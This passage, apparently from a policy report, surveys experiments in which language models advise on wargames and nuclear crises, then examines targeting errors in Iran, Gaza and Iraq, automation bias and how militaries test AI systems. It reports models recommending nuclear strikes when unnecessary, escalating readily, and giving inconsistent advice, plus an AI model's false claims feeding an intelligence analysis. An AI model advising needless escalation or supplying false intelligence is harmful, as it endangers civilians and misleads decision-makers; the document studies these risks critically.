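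Text in different languages can also give different accounts of the same dispute. For example, according to *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), if Chinese-language text is more censored and closer to state narratives, a model's answers in Chinese will tend to have the same limits. Governments can deliberately add to this slant. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, cites evidence that Chinese state-coordinated media appear in training datasets, and that further training on this material can shift a model's answers.

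Bias may come less from the web text a model is first trained on than from post-training, when the model learns from selected examples and from people's ratings of its answers. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that geopolitical bias enters at this later stage, and that the language of the prompt can amplify it. If so, cleaning the web text would do little to reduce the bias, and two models first trained on nearly the same text could lean in different directions.

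### One decision in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested directly whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. The model advises the fictional country Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, Beta cannot retaliate, and the prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win. Touchent gave nine models this prompt 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often three of them launched a nuclear strike when Alpha was already winning and had no need to.

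| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The language a model reasoned in had more effect than the language of the question. When an English prompt told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with their victims, and notes that Japanese has a prefix for people and objects irradiated by the bomb. This explanation is plausible but unproven. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and French, which has no such history, also cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero while raising Gemini's to 100%. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. With only 30 runs per condition, a true launch rate of up to about 10% could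 still produce a result of 0%.

### Simulated nations and the literature on escalation

The best-known early experiment is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, x, from de-escalation (1) to nuclear attack (6), and scored each as

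2^x − 4,

which gives −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. They differed a great deal, however, and GPT-4 took no violent action in that scenario.

Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may lean towards escalation because they are trained on the work of international relations scholars, who write mostly about how nations escalate and much less about how they step back. The wider historical record could have the same slant if a crisis that ends quietly leaves fewer memoirs and histories than a war, much as single killings in Iraq left fewer press reports than car bombs. The team said its hypothesis still needed testing, and later experiments on crisis advice don't seem to have tested it. Researchers could test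 it directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with many more accounts of defused crises, and comparing their advice.

The team's own results suggest that the literature is at most part of the explanation. GPT-3.5 escalated far more than GPT-4, although both are OpenAI models and probably learned from much of the same scholarship. Rivera and colleagues also ran a version of GPT-4 without post-training, and 7% of its actions in the peaceful scenario were nuclear, compared with none of the finished model's. That would fit a violent slant in the raw text that post-training suppresses. But models without post-training also follow instructions poorly, so some of those strikes may have been close to random.

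### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In more than 600 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions available. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves.

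GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight in games with a deadline. A tester who had used only open-ended games would have judged it cautious. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios whose stakes also differed, so the effect of time pressure alone is uncertain. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but twice the game's random accidents turned a lesser choice into one.

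Payne suggests that one possible reason for these results is that Cold War strategic writing often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Another is that models have no fear of nuclear war. He also observes that the historical record is thin, since in 80 years of nuclear weapons, none has been used in a crisis between great powers.

### Why a new crisis is unfamiliar

A language model has no direct knowledge of events after its training data end, even if it has learned from most of recorded history. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) calls this training cutoff an absolute boundary. Staff can supply the missing facts by pasting that morning's reports into the prompt, but the model will still interpret them using patterns from older crises. If a neighbour's army has gathered at the border for an exercise every autumn and then gone home,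 the record supports reading the next gathering as an exercise too. If the exercise is cover for an invasion one year, the same report has a different meaning, a change known as concept shift.

New crises also combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether both sides have nuclear weapons or whether an election is near, can combine in about a million ways (2^20). Five hundred well-documented crises would cover at most 0.05% of these combinations. A model can still reason from partial resemblance, as historians do, but only if it has learned which features matter.

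*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an agent that learned a shortcut in a simple game. During training, the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. *Off Target* argues that conflict is especially prone to such new conditions, and that a system trained for tactical success might disregard the risk of escalation.

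*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) suggests that models learn about older conflicts largely from scholarship and tribunal records, and about active ones from news coverage with competing partisan versions. The paper did not test this, but it did find that heavy media coverage of a conflict does not guarantee that models will handle it carefully.

### Advice that depends on the country

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by swapping the countries in 400 scenarios. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force more than half the time to China, India or Russia. The pattern was largely the same when the researchers kept only scenarios that all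 five countries shared.

A newer test by some of the same researchers gave a different ranking. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to advise nuclear-armed states in 76 crises. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest rate of any state. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so they don't prove that the slant has reversed, but nobody could have predicted the second ranking from the first.

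Such differences are not necessarily a fault. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the sampled answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An officer who plays Pakistan in an exercise would want the model to know Pakistan's policy. But an analyst who asks the same model how dangerous an opponent is could mistake a stereotype from the training text for knowledge of doctrine. The 2026 team declined to call the differences bias because that would require a neutral reference point.

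### The same question, asked again

In the nuclear benchmark, each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the questions, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. Officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore receive different advice.

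An officer who asks a model only once can't see how much its advice varies. If the model suggests a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an officer who asks once will miss that tendency 80% of the time, and one who asks five times will miss it 33% of the time. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer, would make the advice more consistent, but it would also hide how close the model came to giving different advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises and chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

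The problem also appears when models answer in their own words rather than in a multiple-choice format. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five older models on written recommendations, and the answers to the same prompt differed far more than paraphrasing could explain.

### Models against human experts

People are inconsistent too, so the fairest test is to give experts and models the same game. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts to play in 48 teams. The game began with a US carrier group facing Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams with similar backgrounds, in 80 games for each set-up.

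GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Some of the differences were towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets automatically. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

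The models' response to the president's priorities matters more for advice than the overall match. Some versions of the briefing listed these priorities in order: protect US service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding them made GPT-3.5 fire at the Chinese vessels more often, and made GPT-4 less likely to choose the options for holding fire. The instruction thus led to more permissive rules for opening fire despite explicitly warning against escalation, perhaps because it listed the safety of the troops first.

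These figures are out of date because all three models are old. The experiment also asked the models to imitate a team of people rather than advise one. Jensen and colleagues collected no expert answers for their 2026 benchmark, so it cannot show whether current models are more or less cautious than experts.

### Objections, and what survives them

Staff work looks little like these games, since officers ask models for summaries, lists and draft plans, and supply documents that a bare prompt lacks. Payne calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial", and Touchent's prompt intentionally leaves out all moral considerations. Fixed options can also distort answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

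The way researchers count also matters. Nuclear use occurred in 95% of Payne's games but in under 2% of any model's answers to the crises in the nuclear benchmark. His games lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions a turn, or some 31 decisions in all. If each independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 = 47%.

Much of the gap could come from counting games instead of answers. The rest probably comes from opponents that retaliate and rules that reward winning.

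Small changes in wording can have large effects. In Touchent's experiment, adding one sentence that told Claude Sonnet to write out its reasoning in English raised launches from 40% to 93%. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly changed the results for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

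Finally, developers replace models within months. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances in Payne's games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The two models were tested on different tasks, so the improvement may not be real. Even if it is, neither figure is much help in predicting how the next release will behave.

These objections rule out any general claim that language models tend to advise war, and they make every percentage above a poor predictor of how a system in service would behave. They do not explain why the advice kept changing with the choice of model in simulated nations, multiple-choice questions and two-player crises. From 2024 to 2026, the advice also remained sensitive to details such as the country, the language or the framing, although the size and direction of the effects changed. Advice varied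 between identical runs in both the older and the newer tests. Sensitivity to wording is a practical problem for a headquarters even when no single wording is right, because its officers will phrase their questions differently.

### No single operating envelope

Developers can at least define a vehicle detector's operating envelope, such as a specific camera, a range of heights, desert terrain, daylight and certain types of vehicle. A general-purpose language model accepts any text and does many jobs, so its envelope would have to cover tasks, countries, languages, deadlines, documents and tools, which people can combine freely.

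The nuclear benchmark turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts and ran each one five times on eight models, producing 380,560 answers. Adding Touchent's four languages, and a version of each prompt with and without a deadline, would bring the total to about 3 million. That would still cover only multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Generating the answers is affordable, but longer advice, such as a draft plan, needs experts to judge it.

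Testers also can't assume that a model that behaves well on one task will behave well on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the nuclear crises, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to the crises, more than any other model, but refused to cooperate in 69% of its answers on arms control.

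An army can instead set limits for each use, such as allowing one version of a model, with one set of instructions and one collection of documents, to summarise English-language maintenance reports. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Jensen and colleagues similarly warned against using off-the-shelf models for high-stakes decisions without tests tailored to the institution, and suggested that the US Air Force test models against its own doctrine. Such limits help only if the model is used within them. An officer can ask the maintenance assistant which bridge to bomb unless the software blocks the question, and an agent may move from one task to another during a single job. The tests also need repeating for each new version of the model, and the Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days leaves little time for that.

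## Old data and human checks in recent wars

When a strike goes wrong in a war where militaries use AI, people may blame AI for any of three failures. A trained model can make an error, such as marking a civilian as a fighter. A database can be out of date and still list a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left. A person can also approve a target without checking it. These failures need largely different remedies, because better training data would not correct an old database entry, and updating the database would not help if the officer approving the target never consulted it.

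### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN story carried by the broadcaster KEYT.

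The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and posted on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

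Old data is the best-supported explanation. A preliminary military inquiry found that US Central Command officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times story reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the data stayed wrong. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

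The age of the imagery explains less than it seems to. The New York Times put it at seven years, so the pictures date from about 2019. If Amnesty has dated the wall correctly, even those pictures showed a building already walled off from the base. The wall did not prove that the building was a school, but it was a reason to check, and the school's website would have shown what the building was.

Both the database and the human check failed. US targeting procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officers, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated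 warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts. If so, this part of the failure was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because people disregarded a warning that their software displayed.

No public evidence shows that a trained model mistook the school for something else. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). But O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that press reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and the ignored warnings.

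Both accounts could be true. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. Software that ranks targets can work as designed and still move a wrong entry to the top of the list. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school. To answer, investigators would have to disclose when the building first entered the target list, whether software raised its priority, and who saw the alerts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

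Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

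Outdated databases misled American targeters well before Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that his agency had meant to hit an arms-supply headquarters but had located it wrongly. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but the databases that should have exposed the mistake still lacked its current address, and no reviewer noticed.

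### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence for a model error is stronger in Gaza, though it comes mostly from anonymous sources. In April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a machine-learning system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It scored each person from 1 to 100, using features such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. The army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas.

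The remaining 10%, or one minus precision, is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. Out of 37,000 names, that is 3,700 people. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 7% and 14%. The threshold matters more than sampling error. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets changed constantly, depending on where commanders set the threshold. Suppose staff measured 90% precision on the 20,000 highest-scoring people, and the army then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, of whom 60% were militants. Precision over the whole list would be 76%, not the 90% measured in the sample.

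A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. This is label bias, and an audit by people who share the loose definition cannot detect it, because they would count those workers as correct identifications. Affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, is in any case a wider category than membership of its armed wing.

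The officers described very brief checks. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wing has no women. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. But checking the target's sex could catch an error only when the person wrongly marked was a woman. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, a perfect check would remove those 370 and miss the other 3,330.

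Some of the errors the officers described came from old information. A militant might have given away his phone, and the system then followed it to the new owner. Officers also told Abraham that the air force sometimes bombed a home after the target had left it, because nobody confirmed in real time that he was inside.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham points to a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an officer from the signals intelligence unit 8200 described using machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas members. The lecture undercuts the claim that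 no such tool existed, but it does not show how the army used Lavender in this war. The army has published neither its audit nor records of its reviews.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system used classification rules that engineers had written by hand, not a trained model, when it shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and another Patriot missile destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

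The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, published in 2004, found several causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery lacked communication links that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to recognise a false alarm.

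Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes an even smaller human role in the F/A-18 case. Officers saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a mass missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. A system that mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile would have raised about eight false alarms, compared with nine real ones. Patriot was brittle in the sense used for trained models, because its rules and its crews'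 habits suited heavy missile fire rather than airspace full of friendly aircraft. Replacing machine learning with hand-written rules therefore does not remove the problem, although engineers can read such rules and see which assumption was wrong.

### Retraining in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone developers have done the most to keep their models' data current. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar found that Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small, selected datasets because they can retrain the models quickly and run them on cheap chips.

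Bondar also reported that AI guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Most of that gain probably comes from the drones' ability to finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, rather than from fresh data. The figures come from people who build and use the drones, not from a controlled trial. Comparing an old and a new version of one model on the same recent footage would be a better measure of retraining, but no such comparison appears to be public.

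Retraining addresses model errors caused by distribution shift, such as new camouflage or a change of season, but it does less to protect civilians. Front-line footage contains many military vehicles and few civilian ones, so a model can keep improving at the front while nobody learns how often it would mistake a bus in a town for a military vehicle. Retraining also does not make people check the model's proposals more carefully. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

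### Automation bias

Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that a human-written intelligence analysis had relied on false claims from an AI model. The account is second-hand and lacks detail, but it describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have studied for decades.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had only the gauges. Others also had a computer aid that was usually right, but they knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front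 of them contradicted it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied the question in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft in pictures as their own side's or an enemy's. After a first answer, some received a suggestion. The researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst, and varied how competent they said that source was. Participants could then change their answers.

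People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the answers. The effect of a little knowledge is a concern for armies, because a short introductory course could move officers from wariness to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public identifying pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting, so trained officers may rely on AI more or less than they did.

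Language models may make the bias worse. Kane and Chaudhry warn that their articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, may inspire too much deference. Precise coordinates can still mark the wrong building, as they did in Minab.

### What a reviewer would need

Armed forces often respond to worries about model error by promising that a person will approve every strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The value of human approval depends on how much more often reviewers reject wrong targets than right ones.

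| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects one in 20 at random | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Looks again at the same old data | 20 | 45 | 8.6% |
| Has recent, independent information | 80 | 45 | 2.3% |

The reviewer who rejects targets at random looks diligent in the records but improves nothing. The reviewers in the last two rows are equally skilled and would normally catch 80% of mistakes. But 75 of the 100 wrong targets come from an old database, and a reviewer who consults the same database cannot detect those mistakes. That reviewer catches 20 of the other 25.

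Reviewers therefore need independent information from a source the software did not use. For a building, that might be a new satellite image, a public map or a school's website. For a person, it might be a second kind of intelligence that does not depend on the same phone. Reviewers also have to use this information, and many of Skitka's students did not. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, though this takes longer.

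The time available for each target is easier to calculate. The US Army targeting cell that matched a much larger one in exercises had about 20 people. Working 12-hour shifts, they would have 240 working hours a day between them, or a little over 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. At 5,000 targets a day, a pace that Kane and Chaudhry cite for Maven, they would have less than three minutes per target. Central Command has more staff than that, and armies prepare many targets long before a war. In Minab, the shortage of time on the first day may not have been decisive, since the analyst's note had been available for about seven years.

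A reviewer also has to know where the software goes wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. An officer who knows that a detector does badly in snow can check the snowy cases twice, but can't work out which cases need extra checking from an average accuracy figure such as "90%". If errors are rare, a reviewer may also wrongly conclude that checking is a formality. With one wrong target in 500, they could approve hundreds in a row without seeing a mistake.

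Finally, the reviewer must be able to delay a strike until the check is finished. A warning that intelligence is old does little good if officers can disregard it for expediency, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab.

Research outside the military gives mixed support for human checks on AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to gain where people outperformed the AI and to lose where the AI outperformed people. A human check is thus most promising on questions that people answer well and software answers badly, such as whether a gathering is a funeral. It could make results worse where software does better, as it may when reading a blurred radar image.

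### People without AI

None of this shows that armies would kill fewer civilians without AI. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

Longer observation does not always prevent mistakes either. On 29 August 2021, US drone operators in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before a strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, meaning that people who expected a bomber read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. A detector without that expectation might have done better, provided its training data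 did not come from analysts who had the same expectation.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors, and that armies could also ask for tools that prevent them but rarely do. The Decoder mentions a proposed tool that would automatically compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. It would only have to detect that two records disagree, without recognising a school from the air, and it might well have flagged the building in Minab.

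Deaths can rise even as the error rate falls if the number of strikes grows. Semafor argues that autonomy could prove safer in the aggregate and still cause deadly errors at scale. If, for example, people choosing targets unaided hit the wrong one in 3% of 6,000 strikes, they make 180 mistakes. If software cuts the rate to 2% but allows 13,000 strikes, there are 260. For the total to fall, the error rate has to drop by a larger factor than the number of strikes grows, unless the faster campaign also ends the war sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the Iran war has not borne out the belief that speed and scale bring victory.

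Nobody outside the Pentagon can do this calculation with real figures for Iran, because it requires assessing each strike afterwards. Lewis considers that assessment more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, since without it an army cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

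## Testing a system before it is fielded

An army that rarely learns the true results of its strikes depends heavily on testing before a system enters service. The US Air Force has long tested aircraft in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications, and operational testing then has ordinary crews use it in conditions close to combat. A system that fails the second stage goes back to the first.

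The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the usual sequence of developmental testing followed by operational testing does not suit AI, because developers keep retraining a model as conditions change and the line between the two stages blurs. At the time, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and the Pentagon's operational testing office had issued no formal department-wide guidance. An official from that office told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be". Project Maven was further ahead. One of its developers had built tools that cut the time to evaluate a supplier's model from months to hours, using test data withheld from the suppliers. But these tools measured a model's accuracy without the sensors, networks and people around it.

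In February 2025, the Department of Defense then published guidance for the first stage, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. An aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly within its limits, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. They can therefore measure a few points and estimate the rest. A trained model may respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs, and testers usually have no theory to predict where this will happen. Estimating its performance between test points tends to make it look more predictable than it is.

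### Factors and levels

Testers first need a statement of the operating envelope that is precise enough to test. One way to write it is to list the factors that may affect performance and divide each into levels. The following is an invented example for a vehicle detector.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, farmland, forest, town |
| Season | Spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Sensor | Daylight camera, thermal camera, low-cost drone camera, radar |
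| Angle below the horizontal | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Target variant | Standard, extra armour, damaged, export model |
| Countermeasures | None, netting, smoke, decoys |

Six factors with four levels each give 4^6 = 4,096 combinations, and a seventh raises the total to 16,384. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes this exponential growth but points out that fewer combinations are distinct in practice. Some are physically impossible, and others become equivalent inputs to the model once software corrects for, say, sensor tilt.

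Buyers may resist listing the conditions under which a system should be tested. Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that a main reason for using AI is that it can cope with conditions nobody listed in advance, but testers need limits on what to test. The list can also be wrong. Omitting a relevant factor makes the test data look more complete than they are, and including an irrelevant one wastes tests.

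Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment for finding which factors affect a model's performance. Researchers leave one combination of conditions out of the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its results on test pictures with and without that combination. They repeat this for the other combinations. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite pictures, image resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both precision and the detection rate. Season affected only the detection rate, and the satellite's maximum angle away from vertical affected neither.

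The season result is weak. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a set of slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), gives it a p-value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. The researchers made ten such comparisons for the two measures, so one result of this size is not surprising. The finding on angle also differs from Shaya's radar experiment, in which accuracy depended heavily on angle, so testers can't simply reuse one sensor's envelope for another.

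### Test sets the developer has not seen

A random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so testers who want to know how a detector performs in a new place have to hold out every picture taken in one place. The same applies to a new season or a new sensor. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a research centre funded by the US government, recommends that developers also hold out entire categories of data when they estimate a model's performance during design.

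Adding test pictures from the same places reduces the random variation in a system's score, but only pictures from other places can reduce the systematic error that comes from testing in too few of them.

Test data become less reliable when they are reused to choose among versions of a system. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and the army scores them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Each score will typically differ from 90% by about one percentage point by chance. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score almost 92% on average, although it is no better than the others. A supplier who keeps the version with the highest score has in effect used the test pictures for training.

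MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that the defence community had in many cases not followed good evaluation practice. It suggests three ways to keep test data separate from training data. The evaluator can use a new test set each time, give the supplier unlabelled pictures and score its answers, or require the supplier to hand over the model. The last option lets the evaluator reuse the pictures, because the supplier never sees them. However, after 20 rounds the supplier would still know from the scores which version did best, so the laboratory also recommends varying the test set between rounds.

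Keeping data apart can also go too far. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that the Pentagon may have no right to see a contractor's training data, and may hold sensitive data it cannot share. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on cannot tell which places are new to it. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends a "data card", a short document that records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers altered them, and their known weaknesses. The guidebook also calls for testers to help check whether the labels are correct, whether anyone has poisoned the data, and whether the data cover the whole mission.

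### Measuring coverage

Testing all 4,096 combinations of the six factors in the invented envelope would be expensive, but testers can make sure that every two levels of different factors appear together in at least one test. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, and each test covers only one of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. About two dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 15 pairs of factors.

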